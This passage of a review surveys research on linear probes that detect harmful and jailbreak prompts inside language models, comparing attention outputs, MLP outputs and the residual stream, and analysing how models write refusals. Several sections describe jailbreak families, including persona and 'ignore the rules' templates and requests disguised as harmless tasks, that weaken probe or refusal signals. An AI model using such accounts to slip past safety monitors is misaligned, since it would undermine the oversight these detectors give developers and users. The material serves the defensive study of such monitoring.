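The small SmolInstruct set could have inflated the chemistry gaps, but it can't fully explain them on Llama or Gemma. On Llama, the probe on MLP outputs scores 62.33% on this set, so even if the residual stream probe scored zero, the set would contribute only 8.9 of the gap's 12 points. The corresponding limit on Gemma is 7.1 of 10.9 points. On Qwen, the set could explain the full 6.6-point gap, but only if the residual stream probe caught almost nothing on it.

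### Training settings and unclear details

He and colleagues trained every probe with AdamW, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. One rate for all sites sounds fair, but it may favour one of them. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so a weight $w_i$ moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step whether the activations are large or small. The resulting change in the probe's score is

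$$\Delta s = \sum_i \Delta w_i\, v_i, \qquad |\Delta w_i| \approx \eta$$

If the entries $v_i$ are ten times larger at one site, each training step changes the score up to ten times as much. The same learning rate can then make training unstable at one site and too slow to finish at another. Residual states usually have larger entries than single updates because they are sums of many updates. He and colleagues apply the probe directly to the activations, without rescaling them.

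It isn't clear which way this biases the comparison. Larger activations could have helped the residual stream by letting its probe learn faster, or hurt it by making training overshoot. Searching over learning rates at each site would settle the question, and would take little compute for a linear probe.

The other settings may favour attention and MLP outputs over the residual stream. He and colleagues varied four of them on Llama: the number of windows, the strength of the penalty and two smoothing constants. For all four, their default value scored best on the biology and chemistry test sets. Their standard probes read attention outputs in biology and MLP outputs in chemistry. If they used these probes for the search, they fitted the settings to the winning sites and tested the residual stream with the same values.

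They also chose those standard sites "based on empirical performance", without saying whether they measured it on validation or test data. If they used test data, the scores of the chosen probes are too high, though probably only slightly. They picked one site per subject instead of one per model, and kept attention outputs for Qwen in biology even though MLP outputs scored 0.6 points higher. Picking the best of three sites also can't create a 10-point gap when the spread across seeds is about 1 point.

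The stated size of the probe raises a different question. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each site provides a vector of 4,096 numbers per layer. A linear probe that reads one site in every layer therefore needs

$$32 \times 4{,}096 = 131{,}072$$

weights, plus a constant. He and colleagues give the size as 262K, which is exactly twice as many. A harmless explanation is that the code computes separate scores for "harmful" and "benign". The difference between two linear scores is also linear, so such a probe is no more powerful than one with a single score, though it doesn't match their equation. The alternative is that the probe reads two vectors per layer, for example both module outputs, or the residual stream at two points in each block. In that case the labels "attention", "MLP" and "residual" would cover more than they appear to.

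"MLP activations" in the paper probably means the MLP output, after the down-projection. The hidden layer of each MLP in this model has 14,336 neurons, so a probe on the neurons of all 32 layers would need about 459,000 weights, which does not match the count.

The main text gives the chemistry score on Llama as 76.33%, but the tables give 81.68% for what appears to be the same probe. Subtracting the 12-point gap puts the residual stream probe at about 64% or about 70%. A fine-tuned language-model classifier scored 66.39%. If the lower figure is correct, the reported probe beat the classifier by about 10 points, but a residual stream probe would have scored slightly below it.

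### The same comparison with other aggregation rules

He and colleagues repeated the chemistry comparison with several other rules for combining token scores. The updates beat the residual stream by 7 to 12 points, depending on the rule and the model. The gaps were widest with softmax weighting and with the sliding-window probe of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues.

This makes it unlikely that the advantage of MLP outputs in chemistry is a side effect of averaging the top eight windows. The advantage could still be a side effect of training, because all these probes used the same learning rate. The repeat covers only chemistry, so the biology results still depend on one rule for combining windows.

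On Llama, the choice of site mattered more in chemistry, and the aggregation rule mattered more in biology. In chemistry, moving from the residual stream to MLP outputs improved the score by 12 points, while replacing the sliding-window probe's aggregation rule with the paper's own improved it by 2.75 (from 78.93% to 81.68%). In biology, the same change of rule improved the score by 16.8 points (from 65.35% to 82.15%), while moving to the best site improved it by 1.5.

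He and colleagues also tested whether biology probes still work on disguised text. They encoded the user's messages with five ciphers, such as swapping neighbouring letters or replacing each letter with a number. The probes' AUROC fell to between 57% and 67%, because Llama could not read the text. When they fine-tuned Llama to read and write each cipher, without changing the probes, the AUROC rose to between 96% and 99%. So a probe can keep working after fine-tuning changes the model. They did not compare sites in this experiment, so it does not show whether probes at some sites withstand such changes better than others.

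### Fifty-five kinds of harm, ten prompts each

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained separate linear probes for 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. It compared attention outputs with the residual stream on Llama 3.1 8B, one layer at a time, and did not test MLP outputs. Each probe learned to tell ten harmful prompts from ten ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

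| Measure | Attention output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on held-out data | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Mean AUROC on held-out data | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Mean accuracy on other datasets | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Attention outputs do best on every line. Shah and colleagues call them better on practically all metrics, but there is little evidence for that judgement.

The first problem is the held-out data. The study used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Each probe has 20 prompts, so its test set should contain two, which allows only accuracies of 0, 0.5 and 1. But the reported accuracies for single probes on attention outputs are all above 0.84 and average about 0.9, so the study must have scored individual tokens or averaged over repeated runs. If it split the data by token, tokens from the same prompt ended up in both the training and test sets, and the accuracies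 would partly reflect the probes recognising prompts they had already seen.

The 55 categories also provide much less than 55 independent comparisons. All the probes share the same ten benign prompts, so an unrepresentative choice of these would affect every one of them. Shah and colleagues also found that the trained probes on attention outputs are nearly copies of one another. They stacked the 55 weight vectors of a layer and computed how much of their combined squared length lies along the best single direction:

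$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{55} \sigma_k^2}$$

where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the stack, in descending order. The share was at least 95% in every layer except the second to last. They read this as evidence that harmfulness occupies a very simple region of activation space. It is also what one would expect if all 55 probes had mainly learned how text from the harmful dataset differs from ten Alpaca prompts.

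Other results fit this less favorable interpretation. On 300 unrelated prompts, the weapons probe from layer 16 scored "the" and "Halifax" higher than "terrorism". The probes also flagged a sentence about a chef sharpening "kitchen knives and other cooking weapons".

A few failed probes may account for a good part of the AUROC gap of 0.09, which is much larger than the accuracy gap of 0.01. The worst residual stream probe had an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing. Probes on attention outputs can fail this badly too. In a follow-up test on another model, Qwen2 7B, the worst AUROC for attention outputs was 0.35 after removal of each probe's first direction.

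The test on other datasets is the most informative of the three because it tried the probes on new material. Shah and colleagues used 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 mathematics problems from GSM8K, and took the highest score from any of the 55 probes. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The gap between 0.65 and 0.60 is ten prompts out of 200, or about one standard error if the two sites' errors were independent. Averaging over layers removes only some of the noise, because every layer was tested on the same 200 prompts.

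Both kinds of probe did well on the mathematics problems, and most of their errors were missed harmful prompts. On attention outputs, detection was best in the middle layers and got worse towards both ends of the network. Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as on how the probe ranks the prompts, so probes at a site could rank the prompts well and still have low accuracy because their thresholds were badly placed. An AUROC for the same 200 prompts would have shown whether the ranking or the thresholds were at fault.

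Shah and colleagues' results on Qwen2 7B show that held-out scores can be misleading. Probes on attention outputs had a mean AUROC of 0.98 on held-out data, slightly better than on Llama. On HarmBench, however, they did much worse than on Llama and classified most harmful prompts as safe, and their performance varied widely from layer to layer. Shah and colleagues did not test probes on the residual stream of Qwen2 7B, so the evidence for the advantage of attention outputs comes only from Llama.

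Using the directions to change Llama's behaviour gave mixed results. Steering the model away from harm raised its share of safe answers from 89% to as much as 100% with the direction from attention outputs, and to about 92% with the one from the residual stream. Removing all 55 directions from the activations worked better in the residual stream, where 94% of answers were safe, than in attention outputs, where 91% were.

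Ten prompts per category are far too few to show that attention outputs are the better site, but enough to suggest that they are worth testing on Llama.

### Jailbreak prompts in eight models

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) tried to distinguish jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past a model's safeguards, from benign ones. They compared attention outputs with layer outputs, which correspond to the residual stream after each block. They used seven transformers, including base, instruction-tuned and abliterated versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The eighth model, Mamba2, has no attention, so they read the output of its closest equivalent, the mixer module.

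Their classifier isn't a linear probe on the activations. For each layer and site, they arranged the activations of all prompts in a three-dimensional array, indexed by prompt $n$, token position $t$ and vector entry $i$, and approximated it by 20 simple patterns:

$$X_{n,t,i} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{n,r}\, b_{t,r}\, c_{i,r}$$

The 20 numbers $a_{n,1}, \dots, a_{n,20}$ summarise prompt $n$, and a small classifier uses them to predict whether it is a jailbreak.

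Both sites reached high F1 scores (a combined measure of what share of jailbreaks the classifier finds and what share of its alarms are correct) from early layers on. For practical purposes, the residual stream did as well as the other site.

The two sites may still differ in how well they suit probes in general. Most of the jailbreaks are instructions to adopt a persona or ignore the model's rules, and their recognisable style makes them easy to detect, so two sites of different quality can both score near the top. The 20-number summary also hides differences between sites. The method computes it without the labels, keeping the patterns that best reconstruct the activations, so it may discard a faint signal that a linear probe would have found.

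Kadali and Papalexakis found a clearer difference when they tried to stop jailbreaks on the abliterated Llama model by skipping whichever components looked most suspicious for a given prompt. Skipping whole layers blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 benign answers intact, compared with 61 and 92 when they skipped only attention modules. They conclude that layer outputs capture more of the computation behind jailbreaks. But skipping a layer is a bigger intervention, because it removes the MLP as well as the attention module, and they counted garbled answers to jailbreak prompts as blocked jailbreaks. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer the residual stream for detection.

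### A disagreement over MLP outputs

Weng and colleagues trained linear probes on general harmful and harmless prompts in 36 versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including the three that He and colleagues used. Averaged over layers, probes on attention outputs had a higher AUROC than probes on MLP outputs in all 36. At first sight, this conflicts with the chemistry results of He and colleagues, who found the opposite on all three models.

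Both findings can be true. Weng and colleagues used a separate probe for each layer and read only the token just before the answer begins, so weak layers lower the average. The probe used by He and colleagues read every token of exchanges averaging about 3,000 tokens, and it could give little or no weight to layers that didn't help. A site with a few excellent layers and many poor ones would therefore do badly on Weng's measure and well on He's.

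Weng and colleagues also trained probes on the residual stream, but only to measure how much its AUROC changes when a module adds its update. Attention outputs raised the AUROC in early layers, while MLP outputs left it about the same or slightly lower. These results don't show how the residual stream ranks against attention outputs and MLP outputs as the input to a probe.

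## What attention outputs and MLP outputs each carry

Weng and colleagues found that attention outputs reveal harm in ordinary requests better than MLP outputs do. They also found that MLP outputs do more to make the model refuse. Attention outputs are therefore the natural first choice for a harm probe, although MLP outputs performed best in the chemistry tests of He and colleagues.

### Many positions or one

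Suppose two prompts end with "Which garden plants are poisonous to dogs?", but one starts with "I've just adopted a puppy" and the other with "My neighbour's dog barks all night and I've had enough". The question's tokens are the same in both prompts, so only attention can make the vectors at those positions differ. At the question mark, an attention head can give weight to both "poisonous" and "had enough" and add a mixture of their values to the residual stream. An MLP can respond to the combination only after attention has brought both parts to one position.

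At the word "bomb", the MLP takes the vector for "bomb" as its input and can respond to it, but it can't compare that word with another one. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that MLP neurons cannot directly detect which token is harmful.

At any one position, the MLP output $m$ is a fixed function of a single vector, $x_{\text{mid}}$. It therefore can't contain information about harm that this vector lacks:

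$$I(y;\, m) \le I(y;\, x_{\text{mid}})$$

Here $y$ is the label (harmful or benign) and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This limit doesn't apply to attention outputs, because they draw on other positions. The inequality covers all information, including patterns a linear probe can't detect. An MLP could still turn such a pattern into one that a linear probe detects easily, so only experiments can show whether MLPs make harm easier to detect.

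### Four measures of an update

Weng and colleagues studied 18 pairs of models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters per model. Each pair consists of a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version. Extra training, called post-training, teaches the second version to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones.

The prompts are 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, each paired with a harmless request of similar wording. The probes were trained on 70 of these pairs and tested on the other 30. They read the position just before the answer begins or, in base models, the last token of the prompt.

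The simplest measure is the AUROC of a linear probe on the update itself, either $a_\ell$ or $m_\ell$ in block $\ell$. It shows how well a probe at that site can detect harm.

The separability gain is the change in a residual-stream probe's AUROC when the module adds its update:

$$\delta_\ell^A = \mathrm{AUROC}[x_\ell + a_\ell] - \mathrm{AUROC}[x_\ell]$$

$$\delta_\ell^M = \mathrm{AUROC}[x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell] - \mathrm{AUROC}[x_\ell + a_\ell]$$

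The refusal evidence score (RES) measures how strongly a residual state $h$ favours refusing. Weng and colleagues treat $h$ as if it were the model's final state, and apply the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to get a score $z_v$ for every vocabulary token $v$. They then compare two sets of eight words:

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c}$$

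The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains words that often start refusals, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", and $\mathcal{C}$ contains words that start helpful answers, such as "Sure" and "Here". If the refusal words have a combined probability of 20% and the compliance words 5%, the RES is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4.

The refusal writing score (RWS) is the change in this number when a module adds its update:

$$\mathrm{RWS}_\ell^A = \mathrm{RES}(x_\ell + a_\ell) - \mathrm{RES}(x_\ell)$$

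$$\mathrm{RWS}_\ell^M = \mathrm{RES}(x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell) - \mathrm{RES}(x_\ell + a_\ell)$$

Weng and colleagues subtract the average RWS on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, because a module that pushed the output towards "Sorry" on every prompt would have a high RWS without responding to harm. All the refusal-writing figures below are these differences.

### How a readable update can add nothing

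An update can have a high AUROC and a separability gain of zero. The table shows this with four invented prompts and single-number vectors, so each number can serve directly as a probe's score. The MLP output is half the value already in the stream. The attention output adds new information about the second harmful prompt.

| | Stream | MLP output | Stream + MLP output | Attention output | Stream + attention output |
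|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Harmful prompt 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Benign prompt 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Benign prompt 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −1 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A probe does equally well on the attention output and the MLP output, with an AUROC of 0.75 on each. Adding the MLP output to the stream doesn't change the order of the prompts, so its gain is zero. Adding the attention output moves the second harmful prompt above both benign ones, for a gain of 0.25.

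The separability gain is therefore a poor guide to where to place a probe. It measures how much a module contributes to the stream, but a probe on the module's update can use any readable signal, even one copied from the stream.

### Attention outputs separate harmful prompts early

Attention outputs outperformed MLP outputs in all 36 models, with the widest gap in the early layers and a narrower one in deeper layers. MLP outputs also did better than chance, but their separability gains were about zero, unlike those of early attention outputs, so they behaved much like the copy in the table.

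All 36 models were tested on the same 60 prompts, so their results amount to far fewer than 36 independent confirmations. But the result held across model families and sizes, both before and after post-training, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

The separability gains also have a ceiling. Added up over all $L$ blocks, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{\ell} \big(\delta_\ell^A + \delta_\ell^M\big) = \mathrm{AUROC}[x_L] - \mathrm{AUROC}[x_0]$$

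In a chat model, the last token's embedding $x_0$ is the same for every prompt, so its AUROC is 0.5 and the modules' gains can't add up to more than 0.5. If early layers account for most of that gain, a late module can add little to the AUROC, however useful its output. Early layers therefore give a fairer comparison of attention and MLP outputs, and the gains there also came from attention.

A probe may work better in later layers even when the gap is wide in early ones. Weng and colleagues chose attention layers for their own detector by AUROC and ended up with layers 11–13 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 18–23 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B and the last two of 40 in Qwen3 14B.

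### MLP outputs write most of the refusal

In all 18 instruction-tuned models, total refusal writing was higher for MLP outputs than for attention outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the totals over all layers were 12.32 for MLP outputs and −0.05 for attention outputs. Their sum, 12.27, is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the end of the network, and nearly all of it comes from MLPs. This difference means that the ratio of refusal words to compliance words is about 200,000 times ($e^{12.27}$) as high for a typical harmful prompt as for a typical harmless one.

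Most of this writing comes from post-training, which increased the total for MLP outputs in all 18 pairs and the total for attention outputs in 12 of them.

| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of the layers (median) | 23.01% | 63.86% |
| MLP outputs: negative writing divided by positive | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Attention outputs: negative writing divided by positive | 1.66 | 1.20 |
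| MLP outputs: writing on refusal words relative to random words | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Attention outputs: writing on refusal words relative to random words | 0.77 | 1.63 |

The base models' 23% is about what an even spread over the layers would give. Their MLPs also affected the refusal words barely more than they affected random sets of words.

By contrast, post-training did not systematically raise the AUROC for recognizing harm from either attention or MLP outputs. The gap between the two grew mainly because harm became harder to detect from MLP outputs. So base models already represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and post-training mostly connects that difference to refusal.

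The shift of MLP writing towards late layers is less certain than its increase in strength. In the main comparison, instruction-tuned models received prompts in their chat format and base models did not. Weng and colleagues repeated the test on six pairs of models, giving both models in each pair the same plain text. Total MLP writing still rose in all six pairs, but the share in the last quarter of the layers rose in only two, and in Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 25.41% to 22.60%.

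The RES is also biased towards late layers because it detects only what already resembles an output word. If a middle layer prepares a refusal in some other form, the score does not reflect it until a later layer converts it.

Experiments on weights suggest that this happens. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. In one pair of models, copying all the MLP weights restored 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three sets of 30 harmful prompts, while copying all the attention weights restored 5, 2 and 10. In every search, the most useful group of four MLP layers was 8–11, about a third of the way through these 28- and 32-layer models. However, copying all the MLPs also replaces more weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, the basis of the second pair, MLPs have about four times as many weights as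 attention modules.

The choice of word list matters little. Weng and colleagues tried three lists besides the original on three models. Across all four lists, MLP outputs wrote more refusal than attention outputs in 11 of the 12 combinations of list and model. The exception was Qwen3 8B with one list taken from the model's own answers, where MLP outputs totaled 7.16 and attention outputs 7.73.

Chu and colleagues did find individual attention heads whose outputs point strongly towards refusal while the model writes its answer. This can be consistent with the result above because attention outputs in different layers partly cancel. In the instruction-tuned models, their negative contributions still outweigh the positive ones.

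### From recognition to refusal

The measures so far are correlations. To test whether refusal writing depends on what attention supplies, Weng and colleagues took attention outputs from harmful prompts and inserted them in a few selected layers while the model processed matching harmless prompts. They then repeated this while restoring the original MLP outputs in selected layers, nearly all of them later.

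| Refusals of 100 harmless prompts | Unchanged | Attention outputs swapped | Swapped, MLP outputs reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In three of the four models, the attention outputs caused refusals, largely through the MLPs. In Qwen3.5 9B, the swap changed almost nothing.

A control on new prompts compared MLP and attention outputs in the first three models. Resetting MLP outputs removed between 26.5% and 82.8% of the shift in the RES. Resetting attention outputs in the same layers removed at most 19.2%, and in two models it made the shift larger. Resetting randomly chosen later MLPs also removed a good part of the shift. This means that many layers contribute to the refusal.

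Chu and colleagues ran a similar test on single heads. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model", and looked for heads that shift their attention to the harmful word. In five of six models, copying only these heads' outputs from the harmful prompt into the neutral one closed 39% to 71% of the gap between the two prompts in how strongly later heads pushed towards refusal. In Llama 3 8B, it closed only 18%.

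### Reasoning and the start of the answer

Six of the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Weng and colleagues tested them at six positions: the start of the model's turn, the start of the reasoning, three points within the reasoning, and the start of the answer.

Probes could read harm at all six, though less well in the middle of the reasoning, perhaps because those tokens carry a lot of other content. Probes on attention outputs did better than those on MLP outputs within the reasoning, but about equally well at the boundaries. For these models, the choice of site seems to matter more for a probe that monitors the reasoning than for one that reads a boundary token.

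MLPs wrote only a weak refusal signal throughout the reasoning, but its median jumped to 16.76 at the start of the answer. With reasoning switched off, the signal reached 13.94 at the same position, compared with −1.47 for attention outputs.

Part of this jump comes from how the RES works. It compares possible next words, and in the middle of a chain of reasoning the next word is rarely "Sorry", so the score can be low there even if the model has already decided to refuse. A detector based on refusal writing therefore has to wait until the answer begins.

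### Harm and refusal can come apart

In a model that refuses most harmful requests, harm and refusal nearly always occur together, so a probe trained on its MLP outputs could learn to detect upcoming refusals instead of harm. Such a probe would fail on successful jailbreaks, where the request is harmful but the model doesn't refuse.

Weng and colleagues show that the two signals can separate. They computed one score from harm probes on attention outputs and another from the refusal signal that MLPs write. Plainly worded harmful requests scored high on both. Two families of jailbreaks kept part of the attention signal but had a weak refusal signal, and they often succeeded. A third family, which disguises requests as harmless-looking tasks, had the weakest attention signal and the highest success rate, so disguise can weaken the signal in attention outputs too.

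The two scores also complement each other. Weng and colleagues used them in eight models to decide whether to add a reminder to a prompt, for example to be careful or helpful. They averaged three error rates: successful jailbreaks, refusals of ordinary requests and refusals of harmless requests that the model had refused before.

| Signals used | Several layers per signal | One number per signal |
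|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs only | 38.09% | 42.96% |
| MLP outputs only | 34.96% | 41.36% |
| Both | 30.34% | 39.34% |

Using both signals worked better than using either one alone. The advantage was much smaller when each signal was reduced to one number, so some of it probably comes from using more layers. The MLP score here measures refusal writing, so the table doesn't show how well a harm probe on MLP outputs would work.

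### Single attention heads

An attention output sums the contributions of many heads, which differ widely in how much they reveal about harm. In *AISA*, Song, Xie and Yin (2026) trained linear probes at 15 positions in every layer of a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been tuned to answer everything. Probes on the outputs of single heads had the lowest accuracy of any position when averaged over all heads, but the highest when only the best heads were counted.

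That comparison somewhat favours heads, because the best of 1,024 heads is more likely to look good by luck than the best of 32 layers. But Song and colleagues then chose 16 heads using validation data and tested them on separate prompts. With an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the heads averaged 0.919 accuracy over 13 datasets, compared with 0.920 for GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model prompted to do the same task. Five of these datasets share their sources with the training data. On AEGIS-2, which does not, the heads scored 0.722 and GPT-5 mini 0.799.

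A linear probe on the whole attention output could in principle find the same signal, but probing only selected heads leaves fewer weights to learn. A probe on sixteen heads with 128 numbers each has 2,048 weights, while a probe on the attention outputs of all 32 layers has 131,072.

Studies find the important heads in different layers. Song and colleagues mostly selected heads in the middle layers. Chu and colleagues found theirs in early and middle layers, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) places the most critical heads of Llama 2 in the middle to upper layers. The studies looked for different kinds of heads, such as those that reveal harm, those that attend to a harmful word and those that the model needs in order to refuse, so there is no reason to expect these heads to be in the same layers.

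### Heads that keep responding under jailbreaks

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied how individual attention heads behave when a jailbreak succeeds. They collected requests that a model refused in plain form but answered in a jailbreak version. Only 176 of about 10,000 attempts qualified for Llama 3 8B, and 378 for Llama 2 7B. For each head in roughly the first 40% of the layers, they measured how strongly its output pointed towards refusal.

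| Heads | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 416 | 480 |
| Respond to harm, about equally under jailbreaks | 80 | 43 |
| Respond to harm, more weakly under jailbreaks | 21 | 20 |
| Respond to harm, more strongly under jailbreaks | 17 | 19 |

The weakened heads were mostly in the first four layers, and the strengthened ones mostly in layers 5–12. A smaller test on Llama 3 70B, with only 40 successful jailbreaks, showed a similar pattern. Most heads that respond to harm keep doing so when a jailbreak succeeds, which is good for detection.

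Yin and colleagues turned this into a detector that compares each component's activation with its usual value on benign prompts and averages the highest results. They call the method training-free, although they used labelled prompts to select the components and set the threshold. On ten datasets, the detector on Llama 3 8B had an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for harmful and benign prompts) of 0.888, compared with 0.880 for the dedicated classifier WildGuard. On Llama 2 7B, the detector scored only 0.752.

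The false alarms are a more serious problem. The detector on Llama 3 8B flagged 58% of benign prompts chosen because safety systems often misjudge them. This may be because the strengthened heads respond to the wording of the jailbreak. In an analysis of individual tokens, the words of the harmful request affected weakened and strengthened heads about equally, and the words of the jailbreak template caused the difference. A detector that relies on strengthened heads could therefore flag a harmless prompt written in the style of a jailbreak.

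It is also unclear whether the detector reads only attention heads, because its list for Llama 3 8B has 1,055 components and the model has only 1,024 heads.

Yin and colleagues left MLPs out of their analysis of attention heads because their method traces the refusal direction backwards through linear operations, which works for a head's values but not for an MLP's nonlinear function. They stress that this was a choice of scope and that MLPs might turn a representation of harm into a refusal, a role that Weng and colleagues reported four months later. The study by Yin and colleagues shows that attention heads still carry a usable signal during a successful jailbreak, but not whether MLP outputs carry a better one.

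## Why the sum can be harder to read than its parts

The residual stream contains every module update, yet the probes of He and colleagues did better on attention or MLP outputs than on the stream, by up to 12 points in chemistry. Their experiments don't show why. Other updates in the sum could obscure the signal, a linear probe on the stream might not be able to separate the two modules' outputs, or the training settings could be a poor fit for the stream. Some other comparisons use a measure that makes the stream look worse than it is.

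The more likely causes of this result are the mixing of attention and MLP outputs within a block, imperfect probe training and too little data. The most intuitive explanation, that the sum drowns out the harm signal, is a poor one here because the probe reads every layer and can in principle subtract one state from the next to recover what each block added. Researchers have measured several of these factors, but not how much each one lowers a harm probe's score.

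| Explanation | Measured or proved | Still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | The stream grows with depth, and most updates are small beside it | That this hides harm from a trained probe |
| Cancellation | Many early updates point partly against the stream | That they cancel signs of harm |
| Mixing within a block | A linear probe on post-block states must give both modules' outputs the same weights | That this costs a harm probe much |
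| Training | The stream grows with depth and contains a few enormous values | That these lower the score of a stream probe |
| Cosine distance | It can differ twentyfold between two sites that are equally easy to separate | How much of a published gap this explains |

### Dilution by other updates

Suppose one entry of an MLP output averages +1 on harmful prompts and −1 on benign ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If the values follow bell curves, the AUROC depends only on the gap $D$ between the class averages and the standard deviation $\sigma$:

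$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With $D = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the AUROC is 0.92.

The block then adds this output to a stream whose matching entry varies with a standard deviation of 3, for reasons unrelated to harm. The gap is still 2, but the variances of independent terms add, so $\sigma$ rises to $\sqrt{1 + 9} = 3.16$ and the AUROC falls to 0.67. Nine independent updates with a standard deviation of 1 each, which a transformer adds in four and a half blocks, are enough to give the stream a standard deviation of 3.

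The stream does grow as updates pile up. When a module adds an update $u$ to a state $x$, the squared length becomes

$$\lVert x + u \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + 2\,x^\top u + \lVert u \rVert^2$$

so the state gets longer unless $u$ points far enough against it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) adds that updates tend to point along the stream, because each module takes the stream as its input, and this makes the growth faster. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out the simplest case, in which the updates are independent and have length 1. After $n$ of them, the expected squared length is $n$. A model with 32 blocks adds 64 updates, so its final state would be about eight times as long as any one of them.

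*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the norm of GPT2-XL's residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer, or roughly eightfold over 48 layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran ten mathematics problems through Llama 3.1 70B and found that the stream grew faster than the updates each layer adds to it. Relative to the stream, the updates shrank sharply around the middle of the network, attention outputs most of all, and grew again only in the last few layers.

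The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two countermeasures that a large model from November 2026 still needed. The model normalises every update before adding it to the residual stream, and it shrinks the stream according to the number of updates so far.

A residual stream vector can be long without hurting a probe, because its length includes variation in every direction and only variation along the direction the probe reads can lower the probe's score.

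### How a probe gets round dilution

A probe can avoid the noise if it finds a quiet direction. Suppose the MLP writes the same signal into two entries, and the rest of the stream varies only in the first. A probe with weights (0, 1) ignores the noisy entry and is back at an AUROC of 0.92. For bell-shaped data with the same spread in both classes, the best possible linear probe achieves a separation of

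$$D_{\text{best}} = \sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$$

standard deviations, where $\delta$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma$ describes how the entries vary, and vary together, within each class. The inverse gives the most weight to directions with little variation. In a stream with 4,096 entries, the signal has many chances to reach into a quiet direction.

A probe can also cancel the noise. If it reads the states before and after the MLP, it can give them opposite weights:

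$$w^\top(x_{\text{mid}} + m) - w^\top x_{\text{mid}} = w^\top m$$

The variation in the earlier state disappears, and the AUROC is 0.92 again.

The rest of the stream may also carry signs of harm. If the earlier state also separates the classes by 2 standard deviations, and the two signals vary independently, their sum has an AUROC of 0.98, higher than either signal's alone.

A probe needs enough training data to find a direction with a weak signal. Shah and colleagues trained each probe on about 20 prompts, while a vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries. With so few prompts, many sets of weights separate the training data perfectly, including some that rely on noisy entries and fail on new prompts. Dilution is therefore mostly a problem when training data is scarce, and more examples should reduce it.

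Evidence from real models is mixed, and some of it suggests that dilution is not a general rule. Weng and colleagues found that adding an MLP output left the AUROC of a stream probe about the same or slightly lower. If each addition obscured much of the earlier signal, the AUROC should have dropped noticeably. However, they used short, plainly worded prompts and probed only the last position, so the result may not apply to long exchanges.

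The residual stream can also be easier to read than its parts, as one study found on a task unrelated to harm. Zhao and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3 8B to detect whether a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Performance rose until layer 14 at all three sites. In later layers, probes on the residual stream were clearly more accurate than those on attention and MLP outputs, even though the stream by then contained dozens of other updates. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the attention and MLP modules had stopped adding information about the conflict. The stream still carried what earlier modules had written.

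The training method may have favoured the residual stream, though, because it used the same penalty at every site, $3 \times 10^{-4}$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the entries at one site are ten times as large, a probe there can produce the same scores with weights a tenth as large, which makes its penalty a tenth as large too.

### Modules that cancel part of the stream

An update can also be easier to read than the sum when it removes a signal already in the state. Suppose a state contains a harm signal $h$ and the MLP writes $-h$. A probe on the MLP output can read the signal by using a negative weight. The addition cancels the signal, so a probe on the resulting state could not detect it, even with more training data, unless it also read an earlier state.

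Csordás and colleagues found signs that models remove content. They measured the cosine similarity between each update and the residual stream it joins, which is positive if the update strengthens what is there and negative if it weakens it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity was negative for most layers in the first half and turned positive around the middle.

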